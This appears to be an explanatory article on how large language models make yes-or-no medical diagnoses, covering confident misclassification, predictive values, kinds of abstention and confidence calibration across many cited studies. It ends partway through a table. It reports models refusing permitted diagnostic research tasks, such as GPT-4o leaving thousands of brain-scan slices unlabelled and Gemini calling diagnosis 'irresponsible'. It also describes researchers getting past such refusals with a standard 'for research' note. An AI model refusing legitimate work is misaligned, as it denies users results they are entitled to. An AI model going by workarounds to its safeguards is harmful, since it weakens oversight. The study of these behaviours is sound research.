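# Confident misclassification and abstention in yes-or-no medical diagnosis by large language models

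## Yes-or-no diagnosis by a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make a yes-or-no diagnosis from a written description of a patient, classifying the patient as either having a given condition or not having it. Like doctors and laboratory tests, the models are sometimes wrong, and they often word their wrong answers as confidently as their right ones. Models also differ in how often they give a yes or no. Given the same evidence, one may answer with a firm yes while another abstains, giving neither answer.

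In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset. One record describes a 50-year-old with six previous pregnancies, a body mass index of 33.6, a plasma glucose of 148 mg/dL two hours after a glucose drink, and no recorded insulin value. Suppose a doctor shows this record to a model and asks whether the woman has diabetes. The reply might be "Yes, she has diabetes," "She probably has diabetes, though one glucose reading cannot settle it," or just "unsure".

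All three replies are based on the same evidence. The firm yes gives the doctor a label and no reason to look further. The hedged yes gives the same label in weaker wording, so a study that records only labels would score the two the same. "Unsure" leaves the woman unclassified, and the model can give that reply for reasons ranging from missing data to a company rule against diagnosing.

### How a model produces a label

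Older medical AI mostly worked by classification. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) describes a classifier as sorting an image into one of several fixed categories, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A language model continues a text instead of choosing from fixed categories, and the continuation may contain a diagnosis.

Blüthgen (2025), in *Technische Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle*, explains to radiologists how a language model generates text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a list of numbers. From these numbers it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. In an example from Truhn and Kather, a sentence about untreated prostate cancer breaks off just before the level of PSA, a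 blood marker, and the model gives "elevated" a higher probability than "low". The model can pick the most probable token every time or choose partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, the model can answer yes on one run and no on the next for the same patient.

The token probability of a label is the probability the model computed for that word at the answer's position in the text. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt that contains a laboratory report, asks whether the patient has COVID, and allows only "Yes" or "No". If the model answers "No", the token probability is the probability it assigned to "No". This differs from a percentage the model writes on request, which is itself generated text.

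Liu and colleagues built their labels directly from token probabilities. Their prompt asked for exactly one word, HIGH or LOW, for the woman's risk of developing diabetes. They added up the probabilities of the various spellings of HIGH, did the same for LOW, and took the larger sum as the model's decision. They also kept the relative preference:

P(HIGH) = (total for HIGH) / (total for HIGH + total for LOW)

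A patient with a value of 0.51 and a patient with a value of 0.99 both get the word HIGH, so the answer doesn't show the margin. In this experiment, the spellings of HIGH and LOW together took up at least 99.9% of the probability on average, so with this prompt any other reply, including "unsure", was very unlikely.

When a model writes a full sentence, the words around the label add no evidence. Training favours text that resembles what the model learned from, and medical reports normally sound confident. Blüthgen also describes a snowball effect, in which each token the model chooses influences the ones that follow, so an early mistake can lead the model to add details that fit it. Truhn and Kather warn that a model may still generate a confident statement when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

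Reading the token probability instead of the model's prose helps somewhat, but the probability does not directly measure the strength of the evidence. Gu and colleagues tested open models from six organisations, all from 2024, mostly on medical examination questions reduced to two options. For most of the models, the token probabilities clustered near 0 or 1 even when the answer was wrong. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that, in models of the same period, the answer favoured by the first token's probability often differed from the answer in the text that followed. Newer models have since replaced these, but the distinction between the token probability and the written answer still applies.

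### Counting right and wrong labels

Judging whether a label is right requires knowing who has the condition. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, uses the term "reference standard" for the test or examination that decides this, and prefers it to "gold standard" because such tests can themselves be doubtful. In the diabetes data, the reference standard is whether the woman developed diabetes within five years, so a correct HIGH predicts future diabetes rather than detecting a disease she already has.

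Comparing the model's labels with the reference gives four outcomes. If a person has the condition, a yes label is a true positive and a no label is a false negative, or missed case. If the person does not have the condition, a yes label is a false positive, or false alarm, and a no label is a true negative.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get a yes. Specificity is the share of people without it who get a no. After a yes, the woman in the example would want to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of yes labels that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

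Take 10,000 people of whom 1% have the condition, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Labelled yes | Labelled no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Without the condition | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The model correctly labels 90 of the 100 affected people "yes", but it also gives that label to 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of its 1,080 "yes" labels, or about 8%, are therefore correct. Its "no" labels are far more reliable, since only 10 of 8,920 are wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the model is right for about 90% of people, while a program that answered "no" for everyone would be right for about 99% and find none of the affected people.

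Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An algorithm published in 2019 looks for a disposition to atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in electrocardiograms with a normal rhythm. It is not a language model, but the share of positive results that are correct is calculated the same way for both. The algorithm's sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In the study population, where 8.4% had the disorder, about 26% of positive results were correct. Among 50-year-olds in general, where the prevalence is near 0.5%, that share would fall to 1.9%.

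The positive likelihood ratio simplifies this calculation and separates the model's contribution from the population's. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and a yes multiplies the odds of having the condition by this ratio. In the example of 10,000 people, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds before the test are 1 to 99, so after a yes they are 9 to 99, which is a probability of one in twelve.

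The language models in the diabetes experiment had likelihood ratios far below 9 for a HIGH answer. When not told which kind of error was worse, the four models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion) labelled as HIGH between 88% and 98% of the women who later developed diabetes, but also between 51% and 72% of those who did not. These rates give likelihood ratios of roughly 1.4 to 1.8, and Haverkamp and colleagues class anything under 2 as hardly informative. A HIGH for the 50-year-old woman would therefore have less than doubled her odds of diabetes. A LOW would have been more informative to her doctor, since it cut the odds to a quarter or less in all four models.

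### Screening, diagnosis and test sets

Prevalence differs sharply between screening and diagnosis in a clinic. Screening looks for a condition among people with no known problem, often before symptoms, while patients come to a clinic because something is wrong. If 30% of patients with a certain complaint have the condition, a yes from a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity is right 79% of the time. In a screened population with 1% prevalence, a yes from the same model is right 8% of the time.

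Screening for rare conditions therefore requires high specificity. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* (2018) suggests 98% or more when few of the people tested have the disease. Raising specificity to 98% in the example cuts the false positives from 990 to 198 and raises the positive predictive value to 31%, so most yes labels are still wrong. *A Roadmap for the Rational Use of Biomarkers in Oral Disease Screening* describes programmes that instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. This is more sensible when a false alarm leads to a second blood test than when it leads to exploratory surgery.

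Papers seldom test models at the prevalence found in screening. Grunau and Linn (2018), in a commentary on *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, describe a study of 100 sick and 100 healthy participants, in which the researcher set the prevalence at 50%. They conclude that such a study cannot provide predictive values. If a model had 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of its yes labels would be right in that sample. In screening at 1% prevalence, only about 8% would be right, so the study's figure would be about eleven times too high.

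Real test sets have the same problem even when they are not evenly split. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on speech transcripts from 34 people with autism and 44 without, a prevalence of 44%. Its set for aphasia, a language disorder, had 715 people with the condition and 352 controls. *ASD-FEAT* (2026), which evaluates autism screening from videos of infants, instead recalculated its results for a general-population rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only 12–13% of positive screens would be correct, and the paper concludes that the score is not adequate as a standalone screener. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 87% at 44% prevalence, but only 23% at 3.2%.

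Bayes' formula can correct for prevalence if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but they may differ. Haverkamp and colleagues note that performance in a curated study can drop in routine care, where patient mix and data quality are different. There is little evidence on whether this happens with language models. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 89% used benchmarks, retrospective data or simulated workflows, and 11% involved real clinical use.

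### Confident misclassification

A confident misclassification is a false positive or false negative given with high stated confidence or no sign of doubt. If a patient does not have diabetes, "yes" and "probably" are equally wrong as labels, but "probably" gives the doctor a reason to order another test. Nazzal (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* that, in medicine generally, an error that comes with a signal of uncertainty leaves room for more information or human review.

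In Nazzal's own experiment, gpt-4.1-nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in invented case descriptions and state its confidence as a number. It was right in 93.5% of the cases that had a correct answer. Where the evidence leaned moderately towards Alzheimer-type decline but included conflicting signs, it was right in 44%, with a mean stated confidence of 73%. These percentages are rough because that group had only nine trials, made from three case descriptions. The mean also includes both right and wrong answers, and it would take many more cases to establish whether stated confidence generally tracks correctness.

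The format of the question also matters to the definition. A model that may return only HIGH or LOW cannot express doubt in words, so its errors come without any warning, even when the two token probabilities were nearly equal. Some of the apparent confidence in such studies therefore comes from the prompt.

Inventing facts is a separate failure, usually called hallucination. Blüthgen gives the example of a model that adds a 3.5 cm mass to a chest CT report when the images contain no such mass. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes an audit in which chatbots fabricated references while keeping a confident tone. A model can misclassify confidently without inventing anything. It can repeat the woman's glucose, weight and age correctly and still choose the wrong label, and it can also invent a symptom and choose the right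 one. A doctor can check an invented finding against the record the same day, but identifying a wrong label requires the reference standard, which took up to five years to obtain in the diabetes data.

Low prevalence makes confident misclassification common even for a fairly accurate model. If the model in the screening example words every yes firmly, 990 of its 1,080 yes answers are confident misclassifications. Adding "probably" to all 1,080 would not help a doctor tell which 90 people to treat. A hedge or an "unsure" is useful here only if the model gives it at a higher rate for the 990 people it misclassified than for the 90 it diagnosed correctly.

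## What an “unsure” answer can mean

A model can avoid a firm yes or no in several ways, and studies of diagnosis often score them all the same way. Suppose the doctor again shows a model the record of the 50-year-old woman and asks whether she has diabetes. The model might respond in any of five ways.

| Act | Example reply | What the doctor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "She probably has diabetes." | A label in weaker wording |
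| Abstaining | "I am unsure whether she has diabetes." | No label |
| Refusing | "I am not permitted to diagnose patients." | No label, and nothing about this patient |
| Asking | "What was her fasting glucose?" | No label yet, and a question to answer |
| Deferring | "A diabetes specialist should decide this." | No label, and someone to send her to |

Only the hedge contains a label, so it alone can be right or wrong about the patient. The other four replies raise the abstention rate, but they call for different next steps from the doctor. The refusal is the least informative because it follows from a rule and would be the same whether the patient's glucose was 90 or 400.

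Researchers often use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer, and treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, giving conflicting conclusions and declining because of possible harm. It calls a reply that declines and then guesses a "partial abstention". Its formal definition combines three scores into a number between 0 (the system answers) and 1 (it abstains fully). The scores measure whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether answering fits human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains fully.

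An abstention score from 0 to 1 suits the designer of a general chatbot, who has to decide whether to show an answer, but it is too coarse for diagnosis. "Probably" scores somewhere between 0 and 1 even though the patient has received a label, and a score of 1 could result from a missing blood test or a company rule. These causes may also be partly separate inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two small models had partly distinct and partly shared internal representations for abstaining because of an unclear question, a gap in knowledge or a conflict with values.

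"Defer" also has more than one meaning. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trains a model to follow a conversation between clinicians and a patient and suggest a diagnosis as early as it reliably can. Its DEFER action means waiting for more of the conversation. The model doesn't ask questions or hand the case to anyone, since the clinicians are already in charge.

### Three reasons for being unsure

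The model may lack medical knowledge. The woman's glucose two hours after the drink was 148 mg/dL, which is above the usual upper limit of normal, 140, and below 200, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A model that never learned these thresholds cannot interpret the number, and more facts about the woman would not help it. It should abstain, or defer to someone who has that knowledge.

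An "unsure" answer can mean that the record lacks a finding that someone could obtain. The patient's record, for example, contains no insulin or fasting glucose value. If either value would change the answer, the model should request it.

An "unsure" answer may also mean that the kind of evidence available cannot settle the question. If the doctor asks instead whether the woman will develop diabetes within five years, no finding available today can settle that. The model should abstain from answering yes or no, but it can still give her risk as a probability. When a different kind of test would settle the question, as a biopsy does for many suspected cancers, the model should defer to that test.

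A policy refusal fits none of these reasons, because the rule applies regardless of the evidence. Asking for a test result and deferring to the test are harder to tell apart. A clinician or a model that asks will answer once the result is in, while one that defers leaves the answer to the test or a colleague.

Some evidence suggests that physicians disagree more when information is missing than when the medicine itself is ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a dataset in which physicians graded chatbots' replies to medical questions. A separate group of physicians had tagged the questions by type of uncertainty. The graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as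 the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. These physicians were grading replies rather than diagnosing patients, and the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result still suggests that filling gaps in a record would remove some disagreement that further debate over the same record would not.

An "unsure" answer does not by itself show why it was given. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes physicians and models grading clinical answers with an "abstain" label available. The physicians were told to abstain when they lacked the expertise, and they did so more often on harder questions. The models used the label differently, and the paper cautions that how often a model abstains describes its behaviour and does not establish whether it represented uncertainty internally.

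An "unsure" answer is more useful when it names the missing finding. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. In its medical example, other models filled in unstated details and chose a diagnosis, while the trained model pointed out what was missing and gave no diagnosis. Such an answer abstains, but it also works as a question if the doctor can obtain the finding.

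A model's response may also include a request for information that makes little difference to its answer. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Emergency Plastic Surgery Decision-Making* (Borna, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2024) tested then-current versions of Gemini and ChatGPT-4 on 30 invented emergencies, first without and then with physical examination findings. Gemini's responses often included requests for those findings. With them, its main diagnosis was right in 20 cases instead of 16, but its scores did not improve significantly. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the results give little support to the idea that Gemini's errors were due to the missing findings.

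### Replies that are hard to classify

"Probably yes, but see a doctor" is a hedged yes with advice attached. It is not a deferral, because the model has answered the question itself. It could count as an abstention under the broader definition, because Wen and colleagues list cautious answers with disclaimers among their five types of abstaining expression.

In screening, this choice can change how many false alarms are recorded. Suppose the model in the earlier screening example worded all 1,080 of its yes answers this way. A scorer who treated them as deferrals would record no false alarms, even though 990 healthy people had been told they probably had the condition. Treating them as deferrals is still defensible, because a patient who reads this reply books an appointment, so its practical effect is a referral. A study can account for both points by recording the label and the recommended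 next step separately.

A "no" followed by a long disclaimer still counts as a "no". If the model gives that answer for a woman who has diabetes, it has missed the diagnosis. A hedge expresses doubt about the particular patient, such as "her insulin value is missing, so this is uncertain". A standard disclaimer doesn't count as a hedge because it accompanies every answer, not just the doubtful ones.

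Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. If disclaimers were counted as hedges, hedging would appear to have fallen sharply over those years even if the models had become no more definite about any patient.

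A refusal is hardest to interpret when the model gives a label after the user tries again. For *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?* (2025), Sozer, Sahin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Grok in November and December 2024 whether single slices of brain scans showed anything abnormal. When a reply lacked a correctly formatted answer, their program resent the request up to twice, each time in a fresh session. Gemini and Grok labelled all 35,711 slices on the first attempt. GPT-4o never labelled 10,006 of them (28%), and it refused more than 15,000 requests about slices that it later labelled. It sometimes gave ethical objections as its reason and sometimes an inability to decide, in some cases for the same slice.

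If the model first refused by citing a rule, its later label is its first judgement of the case. A study should score it as a label and record the refusal separately. If the model first answered "unsure" for lack of evidence, repeating the question adds no evidence, so the doctor has no reason to trust the resulting label more than the "unsure". GPT-4o's explanations shift, so it is impossible to tell which of these happened for many of those slices.

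### How scoring decides the result

Some studies score every reply without a diagnosis as an error. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* (Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) tested these models, all since replaced, on 324 radiology quiz cases. In six cases, Gemini replied that offering a diagnosis from the information provided would be "irresponsible and potentially harmful". This could mean that the evidence was too thin or that the model was following a rule against diagnosing. The researchers counted all six replies as wrong diagnoses and also marked ambiguous answers as incorrect.

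Gemini named the right main diagnosis in 109 cases, about 34%, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude 3 Opus. Excluding Gemini's six refusals would have raised its score by less than one percentage point.

In the brain scan comparison, the ranking depended on how the study counted unlabelled slices. GPT-4o was right on 74.3% of the slices it labelled, level with Gemini (74.5%) and well ahead of Grok (65.6%). When Sozer and colleagues counted the unlabelled slices as errors, GPT-4o fell to 53.5%, the lowest of the three. Neither figure is a fair summary, because the lower one treats a refusal as a wrong label and the higher one depends on which slices GPT-4o labelled. It labelled a slightly larger share of the abnormal slices (about 75%) than of the normal ones (about 71%). As in the screening example, a program that always answered "normal" would have beaten all three models, since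 about 80% of the slices were normal.

Other studies combine wrong answers and missing answers in the scoring scale. Borna and colleagues gave the lowest of three scores both to a wrong diagnosis and to no diagnosis. A request for examination findings could therefore score the same as a confident mistake, as could the 14 statements in which Gemini cited its limits as a language model. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, a 2025 study of patients with gastrointestinal symptoms, lists "Refusing to Answer" as one of five kinds of diagnostic error, alongside ignoring key clues and lacking knowledge, so readers can still separate refusals from the other errors.

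Excluding these replies from the analysis can also cause problems. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, sent dental X-rays to three models in March 2026 and let them tick a field named "unable to determine". GPT-5.4 ticked it in 227 of 8,460 replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers coded the 227 replies as refusals and left them out of the analysis of diagnoses and treatment. They describe these replies as content-policy refusals, but also suggest that ambiguous images caused them. The field's name and the second explanation both suggest that the model was abstaining. The form also offered "uncertain" as a diagnosis, so a model could abstain without being counted as refusing.

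In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a study from January 2026, researchers answered any refusal on medical-advice grounds with a standard note that the request was for research. They then scored the diagnosis that followed, so the refusals disappeared from the results. The scores measure what a model can diagnose once a user has got past its policy, and they overstate what a doctor who asks once would receive. When a model listed several possible diagnoses, the researchers took the first as its answer, so an open list was scored as a single diagnosis.

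Ge and colleagues penalised a wrong first diagnosis more heavily than no diagnosis when training their model, but their main accuracy measure counts a conversation that ends without a diagnosis as incorrect. The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice clinical cases. GPT-5.2 then chose "None of the above" in over 50% of them, but "I don't know" in only 25% and "I need assistance" in 20% when those were offered instead.

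### Letting models ask or defer

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu gave models separate options for asking and deferring. They took 50 patients from DDXPlus, a dataset of computer-generated cases, and showed the models each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded findings, for a total of 200 evidence states. The models chose diagnoses from a fixed list instead of answering yes or no, but they faced the same choice between answering and holding back.

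The prompt did not show how much evidence remained hidden. The model could name a diagnosis, defer and end the case, or ask a question. If it asked, it received a list of the questions still unanswered for that patient, picked one, and got the answer from the case record. It then had to name a diagnosis or defer.

| First action, as a share of 200 states | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
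| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. A test with only "answer" and "abstain" would have shown that Gemini abstained in 35% of states and GPT in 46.5%, but not that Gemini nearly always asked when it abstained, while GPT deferred more often than it asked.

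The disagreement does not show which model behaved best, because DDXPlus gives the correct diagnosis for each patient but not the correct action for each state. If every state has a single best action, then at least one model missed it in each of the 137 states, but the data do not show which. Some of the disagreement may also come from the models' settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, while Qwen and Gemini ran without a fixed reasoning setting.

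Qwen's requests for more information depended only loosely on how much evidence was missing. It made them in 80% of states with the least evidence and in half of the states with all the evidence. Gemini did so in 6% of full-evidence states and GPT in 2%. A request at that point is understandable, since the model could not know that the record was complete and a real doctor could order another test. In this experiment, though, nobody could answer the request, and the case ended without a diagnosis or a referral.

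It is also unclear whether Qwen asked the right questions. In the 105 states where its request could be met, Yang and Wu compared the question it picked with one drawn at random. Qwen made 71 diagnoses after its own question and 60 after the random one, and about the same share were correct (46, or 65%, against 40, or 67%). Choosing the question may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but that difference could also be due to chance.

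The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two options, decide or abstain. It made 137 diagnoses (by coincidence the same number as the disagreements), 105 right and 32 wrong. With three options, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or deferrals, but new errors on other states offset most of that gain. Qwen also lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. In total, correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78 and wrong ones only from 32 to 30, so the share of diagnoses that were right fell from 77% to 72%.

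In the full-evidence states, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2 out of 50. Half of those states ended in a question that nobody could answer, so Qwen avoided errors there partly by giving far fewer diagnoses. Yang and Wu call the 14 changed errors "rescues", including those that became deferrals, although no one established that those patients needed a clinician's decision. Whether avoiding 14 errors justifies losing 43 diagnoses depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a referral. The comparison covers only Qwen and 50 synthetic patients.

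## Stated confidence and whether it tracks correctness

When a model does answer yes or no, the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. If the model reported 95% confidence when it was nearly always right and 60% when it was often wrong, the doctor would know which patients to check first. But when asked, most models that researchers have tested report high confidence in right and wrong answers alike, although the probabilities they compute internally often separate the two better.

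### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. After the model answers that the 50-year-old woman has diabetes, the doctor types "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" and gets a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Gu and colleagues found cases where a model chose one of two options and then gave its own choice a probability below 50%.

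A researcher can instead read the token probability of the label. This requires either the model's files or a programming interface that returns token probabilities, which not every company offers. For this reason, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their 2024 tests for *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

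*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this for a model that classifies microscope images of bowel tissue. The researchers request the 20 most probable tokens at the start of the label, then divide the chosen class's probability by the total probability of all the classes, as in the diabetes experiment.

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" can hide doubt. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20 and "unsure" 0.20, the calculated confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 75%, which leaves out the 0.20 for "unsure". Token probabilities can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once it has written that the glucose result points to diabetes, "yes" is almost certain to follow, so a high probability may show only that the label fits the preceding text.

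The last way is to repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. If the model answers yes in eight runs out of ten, the agreement is 80%. This needs no special access, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the temperature must be above zero or the runs will be nearly identical. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, generated ten answers to each question, shuffling the options every time, and summarised them with a measure called semantic entropy:

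entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split has 0.50, and an even split has 0.69. Agreement between runs is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that had learned the wrong glucose threshold could wrongly answer no in all ten runs.

### What "90% confident in no" means

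Confidence in an answer is not the same as the probability of disease. If a model answers "yes" with 90% confidence, it puts the probability of disease at 90%. If it answers "no" with 90% confidence, it puts that probability at 10%. To compare patients, a researcher has to convert the second kind of answer:

probability of disease = 1 − confidence, when the answer is no

In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) made this conversion after asking three models whether X-rays of 1,000 children showed a wrist fracture. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. Gemini reported a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude typically reported 95 when it answered "no" and 90 when it answered "yes".

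GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the number were the probability of a fracture. The conversion then turns a "no" with a confidence of 10 into a 90% probability of fracture, when the 10 probably meant a 10% probability. This error made little difference here because GPT-4o's labels were no better than chance, but it could distort the results of a more accurate model. Asking directly for the probability of a fracture avoids the problem.

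### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. If it gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and six are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Real models use several levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, give the usual formula for this expected calibration error:

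calibration error = Σ (number of answers in group / total number of answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

The ten answers above form a single group, so the calibration error is |0.6 − 0.9|, or 0.30.

The Brier score instead takes each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer adds 0.1² and each wrong one adds 0.9², which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Because of the squaring, a wrong answer at 90% confidence adds more than three times as much as a wrong answer at 50%.

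Neither measure directly tests discrimination, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one.

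The table shows three models that each get the same six of ten answers right.

| Confidence reported | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the six right, 80% for the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The model that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the doctor find the four errors. The model in the last row has the worst calibration, yet a doctor who checked every answer with confidence below 85% would find all four.

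These measures can also diverge for current models. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 sorted cases of blistering mouth disease into four classes. Their Brier scores were almost equal (0.104 and 0.109), but Claude's calibration error was 0.25 and Gemini's was 0.08. Many overconfident mistakes would have raised Claude's Brier score, so it was probably right considerably more often than its stated confidence implied.

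The same measures also work for the probability of disease. The outcome is then whether the patient has the condition, and the AUROC compares patients with and without it. Studies of patient records mostly use this version, while studies of examination questions mostly compare right and wrong answers, so an AUROC of 0.8 can mean different things in the two kinds of study.

### Confidence on examination questions

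Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. In May and June 2024, they gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and asked each for the letter of the correct option and a confidence from 0 to 100. The median stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, which was right only about 60% of the time. The median stayed high for both right and wrong answers.

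Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in every model.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

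The token probabilities were also too high overall. For GPT-4o, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was so high that it rounds to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66%. Small differences near 100% therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and rounding to whole percentages could hide them. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

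For GPT-4o, using token probabilities instead of stated confidence improved the ranking much more than the overall accuracy of the confidence scores. The Brier score was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. The advantage of token probabilities also shrank in some settings. On questions from mainland China, their AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B.

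Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their two-option tests, where token probability had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence in 29 of 30 pairings of model and dataset. Their values were much higher, mostly above 0.85 even for stated confidence, but they measured whether the model gave option A a higher probability when A was correct. A model that was right nine times in ten and always reported 90% confidence would score about 0.9 on that measure but 0.5 on the one Bentegeac and colleagues used.

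Token probability does not always perform better than other confidence measures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons disagree, and that which measure looks better can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. One source of disagreement is how researchers calculate token probability. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter. Testoni and Calixto had models write long answers and averaged the probability over all the tokens, most of which had little to do with the choice of option. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on questions from common specialties, that average had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy.

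Repeating the question was the best method overall in their tests of ten open models. They also found a signal that takes less compute, for models that write out their reasoning. They counted the words, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, and trained a simple formula to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. For DeepSeek-R1-70B this gave an AUROC of 0.79 from one run, though training the formula required answers already marked right or wrong.

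### High confidence in wrong answers

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, counted how often confidence was high when the answer was wrong, which an average can hide. In March 2025 they gave four systems 237 questions from the 2024 Chinese nurse licensing examination. Each system explained every option, chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as high.

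| System | Wrong answers with high confidence | Right answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 76 of 86 (88%) | 146 of 151 (97%) |
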